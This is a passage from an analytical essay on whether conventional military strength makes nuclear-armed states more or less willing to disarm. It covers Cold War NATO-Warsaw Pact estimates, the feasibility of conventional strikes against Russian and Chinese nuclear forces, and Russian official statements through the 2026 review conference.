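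Abolition might not have gone ahead even if Thatcher had kept quiet. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* stresses how close Reagan and Gorbachev came to an agreement. The talks broke down over missile defence, because Gorbachev wanted to confine American research to the laboratory and Reagan refused, so the conventional balance was not the immediate cause of failure. But a signed agreement would have had to overcome opposition from the American military and the allies, and Reagan retreated from the ten-year goal within days.

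The conventional imbalance did not prevent smaller steps. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Christian Science Monitor's *Allies to miss NATO chief* reported that Rogers had warned that removing the longer-range missiles would leave the Soviets ahead in shorter-range ones. Thatcher accepted the treaty and supported halving strategic arsenals. But after meeting Gorbachev that year, she told reporters she saw no scope for further nuclear reductions in Europe until conventional forces were in balance, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Her position resembles Perkovich and Acton's view that a weaker army is a better reason to refuse zero than to refuse cuts.

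### Did NATO overstate Soviet strength?

Western governments overestimated the Soviet army in the 1950s. American intelligence then credited it with 175 active divisions and another 125 within 30 days of mobilisation. In 1963 McNamara, as defence secretary, complained that such estimates were making allies despair of ever having adequate non-nuclear forces. He could not see how the Soviet Union could equip so many good divisions when the United States could not afford half the number. Bird and Bird, in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, report that analysts started again from satellite photographs and documents supplied by a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky. The analysts found between 115 and 135 divisions, of which 22 to 45 were skeleton units with few troops, and no basis for the extra 125 on mobilisation.

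The Soviet army was still larger than NATO's ground forces in many respects. In the 1970s, better intelligence revealed shortfalls in Warsaw Pact training and readiness, but Bird and Bird note political and military resistance within NATO to these findings. Other assessments remained alarming. According to Military Strategy Magazine, British intelligence in 1977 expected about two weeks' warning of an attack, and possibly as little as two days.

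By the end of the 1980s both alliances were publishing figures, and the two sets did not agree. Guertner compared them:

| | Soviet count | NATO count |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Warsaw Pact 3.5 million, NATO 3.6 million | Warsaw Pact 3.1 million, NATO 2.2 million |
| Tanks | Warsaw Pact 59,470, NATO 30,699 | Warsaw Pact 51,500, NATO 16,424 |
| Combat aircraft | NATO ahead 1.5 to 1 in ground-attack aircraft | Warsaw Pact ahead 2 to 1 |

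Much of the disagreement came from what each side counted. The Soviet figures included naval personnel and light tanks, while NATO's left them out. Moscow also counted aircraft on NATO's carriers but not its own medium-range bombers. Even so, the Soviet count showed a Soviet lead of nearly 2 to 1 in tanks, which supported the ratio Thatcher had cited at Camp David.

Force numbers are a poor guide to who would have won, and Soviet commanders seem to have been less confident than NATO supposed. Bluth, working from newly opened archives, found that they saw the conventional balance shifting towards the West in the 1980s. Experts consulted for *NATO-Warsaw Pact*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), thought that Moscow saw itself as only marginally ahead and was worried about NATO's technology. But they also believed that Soviet planners expected to win even at parity because of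 their military doctrine. Guertner adds that a long war would have tested the loyalty of Moscow's East European allies.

NATO's fear was therefore reasonable but probably too strong, and for years the alliance based its nuclear policy on an inflated estimate. The same could be true of Russia or China today. NATO kept its first-use policy after the 1963 study, so evidence that American conventional forces are weaker than they look might not reassure either country quickly.

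### The roles reverse after 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's large, mostly Soviet-equipped army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and a hundred hours of ground combat. Precision-guided bombs made up less than a tenth of those dropped but did a disproportionate share of the damage to bridges, bunkers and command posts. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Russia inherited a shrinking army it could barely pay.

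In November 1993 Russia adopted a military doctrine that dropped Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge, bringing its position close to NATO's old one. Conventional weakness is the obvious explanation. American precision weapons were only part of that weakness, because the collapse of Russia's own forces had left it weaker against every possible opponent. The new doctrine changed practice less than it changed stated policy, since East German military archives opened after reunification showed that Warsaw Pact exercises had planned for early nuclear strikes despite the pledge.

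The United States moved the other way. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the military to withdraw all ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,000 in 1994. Les Aspin, a congressman who became defence secretary in 1993, argued in 1992 that nuclear weapons were still the great equaliser, but that the United States was now the country being equalised and would be better off without them. Paul Nitze, a leading Cold War hawk, proposed in 1994 and 1999 replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones.

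The United States would have cut its nuclear arsenal after the Cold War even without precision weapons, because most of its short-range warheads were there to stop a Soviet army that was now withdrawing. Russia also cut its arsenal by thousands of warheads in the 1990s, even though its army was at its weakest and it was relying more on nuclear weapons. Its Cold War stockpile was far larger than deterrence required and expensive to maintain.

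NATO had reserved the option of using nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces were weaker, but it did not copy Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge once it had the stronger army. The Arms Control Association's *NATO's Nuclear Weapons* reports that at its fiftieth anniversary summit in 1999 the alliance kept the option, including against a conventional attack, and that the United States resisted even a review of the policy.

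Pakistan, which spends about an eighth as much on its military as India, refuses to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It has built a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, to deter an Indian armoured advance. Its nuclear weapons did not prevent Indian missile strikes inside Pakistan during four days of fighting in May 2025, although they may have discouraged a larger attack. But Pakistan has not always opposed disarmament. From 1974, when India tested a nuclear device and Pakistan had none, until the 1990s, it campaigned at the United Nations for a South Asia free of nuclear weapons. India has a no-first-use policy that applies even to China, whose conventional forces are stronger than India's.

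### Obama's attempt to substitute conventional weapons

The Obama administration tried to use American conventional strength to advance disarmament. At the National Defense University in February 2010, Vice President Joe Biden said that missile defences and conventional warheads with worldwide reach would let the United States reduce the role of nuclear weapons and remain strong even after deep cuts. That April, the Nuclear Posture Review, the formal statement of American nuclear policy, narrowed the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons, but it did not declare that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack.

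Roberts (2019), a Pentagon official who helped direct the review, explains why in *On Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament*. He recalls that the administration still saw a narrow range of non-nuclear threats, including chemical and biological attack, that nuclear weapons might help to deter. It wanted regional conventional balances "favoring the United States and its allies" before it could make a sole-purpose declaration. The United States thus made its own conventional advantage, which was what Russia feared, a condition for relying less on nuclear weapons. The review's conditions for eventual abolition included the settlement of regional disputes, reliable verification and strong enforcement, but not limits on American conventional power.

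Elbridge Colby, who had worked on the follow-on to the START arms control treaty at the Pentagon, thought that conventional weapons could not fully replace nuclear ones, even for the United States. Colby (2010), in *The Substitution Fallacy*, accepts that precision weapons had already replaced nuclear ones for many tasks. In the 1950s and 1960s commanders needed nuclear warheads because their missiles could miss by miles, and guided weapons largely solved that problem. But better accuracy might not be enough for the harder tasks that remained, such as destroying deeply buried bunkers and finding mobile launchers. He expected American reliance on nuclear weapons to keep falling without reaching zero.

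Colby's larger objection is that conventional weapons may be able to destroy an opponent's missiles but cannot match the devastation that nuclear weapons threaten. A state that replaced its nuclear weapons with conventional ones would therefore keep the ability to strike first at an opponent's forces but lose much of its ability to retaliate. Strategists have usually considered the opposite mix stable, with a strong ability to retaliate and a weak ability to strike first. Sauer's case for conventional deterrents may hold for smaller disputes, but it is doubtful that conventional strikes would deter a government willing to accept enormous losses.

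Colby also reasons that in a world where conventional weapons could completely replace nuclear ones, states would no longer need to threaten devastating retaliation. They would then not need powerful offensive conventional forces either, and could make do with something like Japan's Self-Defense Forces. That comes close to the general disarmament in Article VI. His argument also suggests that strong conventional forces are not enough to make a state comfortable with abolition.

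Roberts calls the results of the Obama policy largely disappointing. Obama offered to cut to 1,000 deployed warheads if Russia did the same, but Russia still objected to missile defence and never discussed this second round of cuts. China agreed only to occasional official talks. The favourable regional balances did not emerge either, which Roberts blames on the 2011 budget limits and two decades of American preoccupation with counterterrorism. He cites a 2018 commission, which found that the United States could lose a regional war with Russia or China. American officials could therefore doubt their strength near Taiwan or the Baltic while Moscow and Beijing feared the reach of American forces. Each of these worries gives a government a reason to keep nuclear weapons.

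Roberts concludes that conditions which seemed ambitious but attainable in 2009 were out of reach by 2016, because other nuclear-armed states believed that only their arsenals could protect their vital interests and would have felt less secure without them. He also found that experts and officials had run out of new ideas and responded to setbacks by urging one another to try harder, and that few people in a polarised Washington publicly supported pursuing disarmament and deterrence together.

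Roberts was defending his own work, and critics dispute his account. He quotes Pifer's complaint that the administration "passed up opportunities to take bolder steps" and replies that there is no evidence that unilateral American cuts would put effective pressure on Moscow or Beijing. The failure of the Obama policy does not settle this dispute, because the administration did not try the bolder steps. It also did not offer to limit American conventional forces, so its experience cannot show whether such an offer would have changed Russia's answer.

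### Which cases do not fit

Conventional weakness has predicted states' nuclear policy better than conventional strength has. NATO before 1991, Russia after 1993 and Pakistan today have all insisted on the right to use nuclear weapons first, and each has cited a stronger conventional opponent as a reason. The Soviet Union in 1986 and the United States after 1991 became more interested in abolition when they had the conventional advantage, but neither gave up its arsenal, and the Obama administration rejected a no-first-use pledge as late as 2016.

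Britain and France are harder to explain. After 1991 the Soviet tanks that Thatcher had counted left Germany, and both countries belonged to the strongest conventional alliance in the world. They cut their nuclear arsenals by roughly half but kept the rest. Russia still had thousands of warheads, so neither country was being offered a world without nuclear weapons. Even so, they showed no eagerness to give up their own weapons for such a world, as Perkovich and Acton found with French officials. Churchill's argument about small countries and big ones probably explains more of their behaviour than the number of tanks in Europe.

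The earliest case does not fit either. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its nuclear weapons to the United Nations if every other country agreed not to build them and accepted strict enforcement. The Americans had demobilised most of their wartime army, while the Soviet Union still had the largest army in Europe. On the conventional balance alone, Moscow should have welcomed the plan. Stalin refused it because he had no bomb yet, and the plan would have stopped him from getting one while the Americans still knew how to build theirs. Pakistan's change of position after it acquired nuclear weapons also suggests that a government's view of disarmament depends on who has the bomb as well as on who has the better army.

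Ukraine, a weaker state, did give up nuclear weapons. It inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia in return for compensation and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so what Ukraine gave up was more a possible deterrent than a working one. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

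## Could conventional weapons destroy a nuclear arsenal?

Colby's doubts about what conventional weapons could destroy date from 2010. Missiles have become more accurate since then, and the United States and its allies have bought thousands of them. Whether these missiles could disarm Russia or China matters most while nuclear arsenals are being reduced toward zero.

A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Plesch and Galileo (2024), in *Masters of the Air*, a study from SOAS in London, list 326 Russian launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles: 128 silos and 198 mobile launchers. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all 326 would be 0.99³²⁶, or about 4 per cent, and on average three would survive. Most of the mobile launchers carry a missile with four warheads.

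Conventional weapons also leave less room for error. In *The Path to Deep Nuclear Reductions* (2009), Gormley, an American missile specialist, points out that a nuclear explosion is large enough to make up for poor aim or a vague idea of where the target is. A conventional attack needs precise intelligence, a carefully chosen aim point for every missile, a quick way to tell what the first wave destroyed, and a command network that can direct a second.

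### Silos

A missile silo is a concrete shaft in the ground with a heavy cover. Silos do not move and satellites can photograph them, so an attacker knows where they are, but destroying the missiles inside is difficult.

Gormley thought this close to impossible without a nuclear warhead. The Tomahawk's warhead weighed 450 kilograms and was built to scatter fragments or small bomblets, which he called a pinprick against a hardened silo. He also considered a Trident submarine missile with a solid penetrator in place of its nuclear warheads. Russian silo covers are domes about 20 feet across and 5 feet high, which gives the surface a radius of curvature of 12.5 feet. A penetrator coming straight down has to meet that surface within 2 degrees of a right angle. The dome's slope reaches 2 degrees at a distance from its centre of:

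12.5 feet × sin 2° = 0.44 feet, or about 5 inches

The penetrator would therefore have to land within about 5 inches of the centre. Press reports at the time put the Trident's accuracy at about 10 metres, nearly 80 times that distance.

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, reaches the opposite conclusion because he considers an attack that does not have to break through the silo's cover. A missile that burrows into the soil beside a silo and explodes can shake the ground violently enough to wreck the missile inside, even though that missile rests on springs. Nuclear explosions also destroy silos largely through ground motion. Governments keep the details of the springs secret, so Snyder compares the ground motion from a buried conventional charge with the motion from a nuclear explosion strong enough to destroy a silo. This gives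 him a lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the conventional charge would still destroy the silo.

The chance that one missile destroys the silo then depends on its accuracy:

Chance of a kill = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius. CEP, or circular error probable, is the distance from the aim point within which half of all missiles land. American cruise missiles have a CEP of less than 3 metres. With a CEP of 3 metres, a lethal radius of 5.5 metres gives a 90 per cent chance of a kill, while Gormley's lethal radius of 5 inches gives about 0.1 per cent. Snyder calculated that the Tomahawk and the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, typically have a kill chance well above 90 per cent, about as good as that of American nuclear ballistic missiles.

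Snyder agrees with Gormley that directly hitting a silo's cover is a poor way to destroy it. A layer of soil or a cage of wires could slow the incoming missile. Some Russian experts he cites are more worried than he is and think Tomahawks and JASSMs can already destroy a silo that way.

Snyder's analysis is more convincing on silos, because Gormley considered only hits on the cover and assumed a Tomahawk warhead that could not burrow. But Snyder's result is a calculation, and nobody has published a test against a real silo. Soil and groundwater also vary between silos.

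The formula also covers only missiles that reach the target. Suppose 70 per cent of missiles get past air defences and work properly, and each of those has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo. One missile would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two would have 86 per cent and three would have 95 per cent. Firing three at each of Russia's 128 silos would take 384 missiles, which the United States could easily spare.

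### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck carrying a missile. A conventional warhead exploding nearby would disable it, but finding it is difficult. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition devoted about 15 per cent of its air sorties to hunting Iraq's Scud missiles, but its aircraft did not destroy any mobile launchers.

Air forces have improved since. According to Gormley, the American military cut the average time it took to attack a fleeting target from two hours in 2002 to ten minutes in 2004. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel kept so many drones in the air that it destroyed between 80 and 90 per cent of Hezbollah's medium- and long-range rocket launchers, usually within a minute of spotting them.

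Gormley warns against expecting the same in Russia. Hezbollah could not stop Israeli aircraft from circling overhead, but Russia has some of the world's densest air defences. It has also operated mobile nuclear missiles since 1976. Gormley counted about 180 of them, with crews practised in camouflage and concealment. The newest Tomahawks could circle over an area, send back pictures and accept a new target in flight, but the attacker would still have to know roughly where to send them. During a two-hour missile flight, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel up to 60 kilometres in any direction, leaving an area of about 11,000 square kilometres to search.

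Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. A surprise attack might catch many of them there. But a president would be most likely to consider an attack during a crisis, when the launchers would probably have already dispersed.

Reconnaissance limits America's allies even more. In *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Kaushal expects this constraint to confine a large European strike force to targets that seldom move, such as early-warning radars, missile stores and bases for interceptor aircraft.

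### Submarines, bombers and command posts

A missile submarine in port is an easy target because it is tied up at a known pier and a cruise missile can pierce its hull. Plesch and Galileo write that all six of China's missile submarines, with 72 missiles between them, are at a single base on the island of Hainan.

Precision strike has changed little for submarines at sea, because an ordinary torpedo can already sink one. The attacker has to follow every submarine on patrol undetected and sink them all just as the strike on land begins. Russia protects its submarines by keeping them in waters near its own coast, some under Arctic ice. A single Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with several warheads each, enough to destroy many American cities.

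Bombers are the most exposed part of a nuclear force, because they are fragile and share a few large airfields. Plesch and Galileo assign 586 warheads to Russia's bombers in 2024. Many of the aircraft were based near Engels, roughly 1,000 kilometres from the nearest NATO weapons. But with a few hours' warning, crews could fly them elsewhere.

Command posts are often the most deeply buried targets. When Gormley wrote, American intelligence was interested in about 2,000 underground sites around the world, and many were too deep for any conventional bomb. He suggests repeatedly attacking their entrances instead. Admiral James Ellis, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2003 that precision weapons could seal such sites about as well as nuclear weapons could destroy them.

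Sealing a tunnel might trap a missile inside for long enough to matter. Sealing a command post would do less, because the post needs only one working radio or cable to send a launch order. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership, and Russia is thought to maintain it. An attacker therefore could not count on preventing a launch by destroying Russia's headquarters.

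### Could an attacker hit everything at once?

Between 2002 and 2008 the US Navy converted four submarines from nuclear missiles to Tomahawks. Each can carry up to 154, for a total of 616, but carries fewer when some launch tubes hold equipment for special forces. In February 2008 a Russian military news agency claimed that by 2012–2015 such missiles could destroy 70 to 80 per cent of Russia's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, and that American missile defences would then intercept the rest.

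Gormley called this "the height of excessive imagination". He doubted that the missiles could break silos, find mobile launchers or get through Russian air defences. Any failure would expose the United States to nuclear retaliation. Snyder's later work removes much of Gormley's objection about silos, but his other objections still hold. Destroying every Russian silo would eliminate 506 of the 1,244 land-based warheads in Plesch and Galileo's table, or 41 per cent.

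Some Russian specialists were more careful than the news agency. Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, who had directed research on the mathematics of nuclear planning and taken part in most Soviet-American arms talks, thought precision weapons threatened silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines in their bases. He did not list submarines at sea, and he said the vulnerability of each kind of target needed further study. Eugene Miasnikov, an arms control researcher near Moscow, published a paper on precision weapons and the strategic balance in 2000, well before Obama's Prague speech gave Moscow a diplomatic use for the subject.

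Plesch and Galileo make the boldest Western claim, that the United States and its allies may be able to threaten even the most deeply buried and most mobile Russian and Chinese missiles without nuclear weapons. They count about 150 Russian and 70 Chinese launchers in the regions hardest to reach, against 4,400 Tomahawks and 3,500 JASSMs, or about 36 missiles per launcher. Allies are buying more, including 821 JASSMs for Poland and 400 Tomahawks for Japan.

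Plesch and Galileo assume that the attackers fire from outside enemy territory, but on their own figures no cruise missile could reach the most distant silos that way. Those silos are 2,400 kilometres inside Russia and 2,500 inside China. They give the Tomahawk a range of 1,600 to 1,900 kilometres and the longest-range air-launched weapons about 2,200. To hit those silos, bombers would first have to fly hundreds of kilometres into defended airspace.

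Flight time is another obstacle. At the cited speed of about 914 kilometres an hour, a cruise missile launched from Latvia would take 53 minutes to reach the silos at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow. One launched at the edge of Russian airspace would take more than two and a half hours to reach Irkutsk in Siberia. To hit both at once, the attacker would have to launch the missiles aimed at Irkutsk about an hour and three-quarters earlier and hope that Russia did not detect them, because Russia can launch its silo-based missiles within minutes of an order.

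Plesch and Galileo reply that a Pentagon advisory board saw nothing compelling about hitting targets within an hour, and that Russian and Chinese radars are poor at detecting low-flying or stealthy weapons. They may be right about the radars, but they leave early warning out of their analysis of Russia's western silos because they assume drones could swarm the radar network. Such an attack would itself warn Russia that a larger strike was coming.

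They also seem to underestimate the mobile force. They write that mobile launchers carry around 20 per cent of Russia's land-based warheads, but their table lists 738 out of 1,244, or 59 per cent. They argue that these launchers depend on fuel and supplies from ten bases, but that dependence would matter much less in the first hours of a war than in a long one.

For targets under concrete or rock, Plesch and Galileo rely partly on the precedent of Britain's two "earthquake" bombs, which wrecked German bunkers in the Second World War by exploding in the ground beside them. Snyder's calculations support the principle for silos. But the smaller bomb, the Tallboy, weighed more than 5 tonnes, while a Tomahawk's warhead weighs less than half a tonne. For China's missile tunnels, which lie under mountains, Plesch and Galileo propose blocking the exits, but they concede that the effect is difficult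 to analyse from public sources.

The study describes its evidence as "compelling – if not conclusive" and is presented as the start of a research programme. It makes a good case that fixed launchers near the borders are vulnerable, but it does not show that the United States could destroy the mobile missiles or the submarines at sea, either of which would be enough for retaliation.

American advocates of air power are less confident in their own side's capacity. The Mitchell Institute's *Strategic Attack Denying Sanctuary* (2026) describes the Air Force as the only American or allied service able to carry out long-range conventional strikes on the scale needed for a war with China, and warns that this advantage is at risk. The institute wants Washington to invest in strike forces, so it has reason to stress their shortage. Still, a Chinese planner reading both publications would find one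 describing an American force strong enough to disarm China and the other raising concerns that the force is too small for a conventional war.

### Prompt global strike

Cruise missiles and bombers take hours to reach distant targets. The Pentagon hoped to avoid this delay with prompt global strike. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes the general concept as broadly supported, but the most practical version met resistance in Congress.

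That version was a Trident missile with conventional warheads. The Navy wanted 24 of them, two on each of 12 submarines that also carried nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon asked for $503 million. Congress refused, largely because Russia might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. A National Research Council panel endorsed using one to four missiles against a fleeting target, such as a terrorist leader. It thought a larger salvo would increase the danger of a mistake, and that no precaution could completely remove the ambiguity.

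Acton's book on the programme, *Silver Bullet?* (2013), lists missions for which the Pentagon might want such weapons, including stopping a new nuclear state such as North Korea from using its weapons, destroying Chinese anti-satellite weapons, suppressing air and coastal defences, and killing terrorists. The list does not include disarming Russia. But a missile bought to hit an anti-satellite launcher in China could also hit a nuclear one, and Chinese planners have to consider both uses.

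The Pentagon then concentrated on hypersonic gliders. A rocket accelerates the glider to more than five times the speed of sound, and the glider then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Its flatter path makes Russia less likely to mistake it for a nuclear ballistic missile, but also makes its target harder to predict. The most ambitious design, the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2, failed in both its test flights, in 2010 and 2011. A shorter-range Army glider flew successfully in 2011, and the Army and Navy now share a weapon developed from it.

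The Army's version, Dark Eagle, has a published range of about 2,800 kilometres, which makes it a regional rather than global weapon. Each battery has four launchers with two missiles each. After several delays, the Army planned to finish equipping its first battery in early 2026. The Navy is fitting the same missile to its three Zumwalt-class destroyers. The United States therefore has far fewer of these missiles than the hundreds of nuclear launchers that a disarming strike would have to destroy.

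Conventional hypersonic weapons could threaten a nuclear arsenal if deployed in larger numbers. In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) calculates that they would destroy silos about as effectively as nuclear ballistic missiles if they were as accurate as their designers intend. The United States argued that New START did not limit hypersonic gliders because they do not follow a ballistic path for most of their flight. Sanchez points out that the United States could take the same position under a later treaty with similar counting rules, which would let it increase its ability to destroy silos without exceeding agreed limits on nuclear weapons.

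Snyder is less sure that speed matters. A hypersonic weapon that relied on ground shock would need as large an explosive charge as a cruise missile, and he is unsure whether a faster weapon is more dangerous to stability than a slower one that is harder to detect. Russia is building such weapons too. Putin announced in 2013 that it had begun to acquire its own version of prompt global strike, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Allure of Conventional High-Precision Strike* (2013).

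### How missile defence compounds the problem

Suppose a state has 100 warheads, and a first strike destroys 80 per cent of them. Missile defences stop half of the remaining 20, so 10 get through. With 1,000 warheads and the same percentages, 200 survive the strike and 100 get through. A government counting on 10 warheads might doubt that all of them would work, or fear that a slightly better defence would stop them too.

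Fixed percentages understate the advantage of a large arsenal, because a defence has a limited number of interceptors. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Against 20 warheads, the defender could fire at least two interceptors at each, and about four warheads would get through. Against 200, it could fire at only 44 and would stop about 24. The table also includes a defence with 600 interceptors.

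| Defence | Warheads arriving from an arsenal of 100 | Warheads arriving from an arsenal of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops half of the survivors | 10 | 100 |
| 44 interceptors, each 55% effective | 4 | 176 |
| 600 interceptors, each 55% effective | 0 | 18 |
| 600 interceptors, ten needed per warhead | 0 | 140 |

*The Offense/Defense Problem* (Gormley, 2016) quotes the physicist George Lewis, who projected that within 15 to 20 years the United States could have 600 interceptors, most of them on ships, able to stop long-range missiles. In 2010 Russia had nearly 50 warheads for every American interceptor.

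The last row shows the effect of decoys. Dvorkin estimated in 2007 that Russian missiles carried enough countermeasures to make the United States use as many as ten interceptors for each warhead. Russia could then defeat even the larger defence with 1,000 warheads, but could do so with 100 only if it protected more of them from the first strike. If the strike destroyed 20 per cent of the 100 warheads instead of 80 per cent, 80 would survive, and 20 of those would get past 600 interceptors.

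Lieber and Press (2017) point out that cutting arsenals while making weapons more accurate leaves an attacker with fewer targets and a better chance of destroying each, even though governments can defend either step as good for stability. They include conventional precision strike and missile defence among the improvements that make cuts more dangerous.

The United States could also attack with conventional and nuclear weapons together, which is a more plausible way to disarm Russia than using Tomahawks alone. Cruise missiles could destroy radars and airfields while nuclear missiles struck the silos. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) attributes changes in Russian nuclear strategy partly to a perceived growth in America's ability to attack nuclear forces this way.

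### Ukraine's drones and the bombing of Iran

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 was a small test of conventional weapons against a real nuclear force. Ukrainian agents had smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hidden them in lorries parked near several air bases. One base, in the Irkutsk region, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them. These counts include aircraft that do not carry long-range nuclear missiles.

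The attack showed that distance does not protect aircraft parked in the open, even from cheap weapons. Plesch and Galileo had left drones out of their study the year before because they considered them tactical. But Ukraine spent about 18 months planning the attack, and most of Russia's bombers survived it. Ukraine did not target silos, mobile launchers or submarines, and a few pounds of explosive would not have damaged a silo.

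Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allows their use if an attack on important military sites would undermine its ability to retaliate. Losing a few bombers fell far short of that threshold because Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. A state with a hundred warheads and a single bomber base might have reacted differently.

Three weeks later the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of more than 13 tonnes each on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawks at Isfahan. At Fordow the crews aimed 12 of the bombs at two ventilation shafts, so that later bombs followed earlier ones down the same holes. Gormley had described this method in 2009 as a promising way to reach deep targets if accuracy improved enough.

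Conditions were unusually favourable. American analysts had studied Fordow for about 15 years, Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The operation used a large share of a small force. The United States has 19 B-2s, each able to carry two of the largest bombs, so the entire fleet could drop 38 in one wave. Afterwards, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A commander who had attacked a nuclear arsenal could not tolerate similar uncertainty about warheads.

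The hunt for Iran's mobile missiles is a closer test of a disarming strike. Israeli aircraft operated over much of Iran during the 12-day war, and Israel said it had destroyed about half or more of Iran's missile launchers. Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning of the war. The United States and Israel fought a longer and heavier campaign against Iran in 2026, and Iran continued to launch missiles for weeks. Those missiles had conventional warheads, so each one that got through did limited damage. Russia and China have more territory in which to hide their launchers and stronger air defences to protect them.

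The bombing of Fordow may be more relevant to a world after abolition, when a disarmed state might rely on its ability to rebuild its arsenal. Enrichment plants, reactors and warhead factories are large and do not move. The United States has shown that it can damage such plants under a mountain if it controls the air overhead. Russia or China could make such an attack far harder than Iran did, but only by keeping strong conventional forces.

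## Does Russia refuse zero because of American conventional power?

Vladimir Putin has said publicly that Russia will keep its nuclear weapons because other countries have better conventional ones. That makes Russia the clearest example of the argument, but a government's public reason for a policy may not be its main one. His explanation can be partly checked against what Russia has built, written and done since then.

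### From Sarov to Valdai

On 24 February 2012 Putin, then prime minister, told security analysts in Sarov that modern conventional warheads were so powerful, accurate and quick to arrive that their effects were comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. He said Russia's foreign partners were ahead in some respects, especially in precision-guided weapons. Russia would abandon nuclear weapons only when it had such systems too, "and not a day earlier", according to RIA Novosti's *No Unilateral Disarmament for Russia* (2012). Putin also wanted every nuclear power to take part, saying Russia could not keep disarming while some of the others were arming.

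His condition is vague. If he meant conventional weapons as destructive as nuclear ones, Russia will probably never have them because, as Colby argued in 2010, precision weapons cannot threaten the same devastation. If he meant missiles as good as America's, Russia could build them, but he did not say how many would be enough.

Putin returned to the subject as president, in his annual address to parliament in December 2013. He warned that precision weapons combined with missile defence could upset the strategic balance and undo earlier nuclear arms agreements, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says New 'Instantaneous' Weapons Pose Danger to Global Stability*. He was worried about whether Russia's arsenal would survive an attack, which bears more on nuclear cuts than on zero. The day before, his deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, had come closer to the argument about zero when he called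 nuclear weapons a "great equalizer" that made aggression against Russia less likely.

Putin gave the fullest version of this argument on 24 October 2014 in Sochi, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a forum for Russian and foreign specialists. He said that Russia insisted on continuing talks to reduce nuclear arsenals. But he warned that if states gave up nuclear weapons or cut them radically, the leaders in precision weapons would have "a clear military advantage", and a disarming first strike might become tempting. He combined the danger to small arsenals on the way to zero with Gorbachev's warning about dominance afterwards.

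Alexey Arbatov, a Moscow arms control specialist and former member of the Russian parliament, thought Putin was exaggerating what the weapons could do but had good reason to worry about them. In *Putin's Valdai Gambit* (Arbatov 2014), he judged that America's planned hypersonic missiles would not come close to nuclear weapons in destroying silos, command centres or cities. Snyder and Sanchez have since calculated that conventional missiles could destroy silos, so he may have been too dismissive about those, but his judgment about cities is easier to defend.

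Arbatov argued for taking the fear seriously even if the missiles could not disarm Russia. Russia was far behind in this technology and relied heavily on nuclear deterrence, so anything that lowered the value of its nuclear weapons would harm it more than the United States. The new missiles would also make it harder to calculate how many nuclear weapons were enough, and might undermine existing treaties. He concluded that any further talks on long-range nuclear weapons would have to cover long-range conventional weapons too.

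Arbatov was less sure what Putin wanted. The speech surprised him because Putin had spent years stressing the need for nuclear deterrence and Obama had by then stopped asking for cuts. He thought Putin might have been inviting serious talks, or softening a speech that was otherwise harshly critical of the United States. APA reported that at a later Valdai meeting Putin repeated that Russia wanted universal nuclear disarmament, and again objected that advanced countries were building weapons only slightly less powerful than nuclear ones and far more accurate.

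### The 2026 review conference

By 2026 Russia was asking for much more. On 29 April Ambassador Andrey Belousov, the head of its delegation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, read out a greeting in which Putin supported a world free of nuclear weapons, with undiminished security for all. Belousov then objected to demands that nuclear powers disarm at once, without "effective alternative security mechanisms", but did not say what those mechanisms would be (Belousov 2026, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*).

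In a second speech, on 5 May, Belousov accused Western countries of pursuing "overwhelming military superiority" through new military programmes and doctrines. He said nuclear disarmament had to be an integral part of general and complete disarmament, and that there was "no viable alternative to this universal formula". He also said states could make no tangible progress towards nuclear zero unless they first did more to reduce the potential for conflict between them. He referred delegates to two working papers, WP.38 and WP.39, for the wording Russia wanted in a final document, but the conference ended without agreeing on one.

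Unlike Putin, Belousov did not mention precision weapons in either speech. Most of his specific complaints in May were about nuclear weapons, including the American bombs in allied European countries, France's plans to involve neighbouring countries in its deterrent, and talk of a European bomb.

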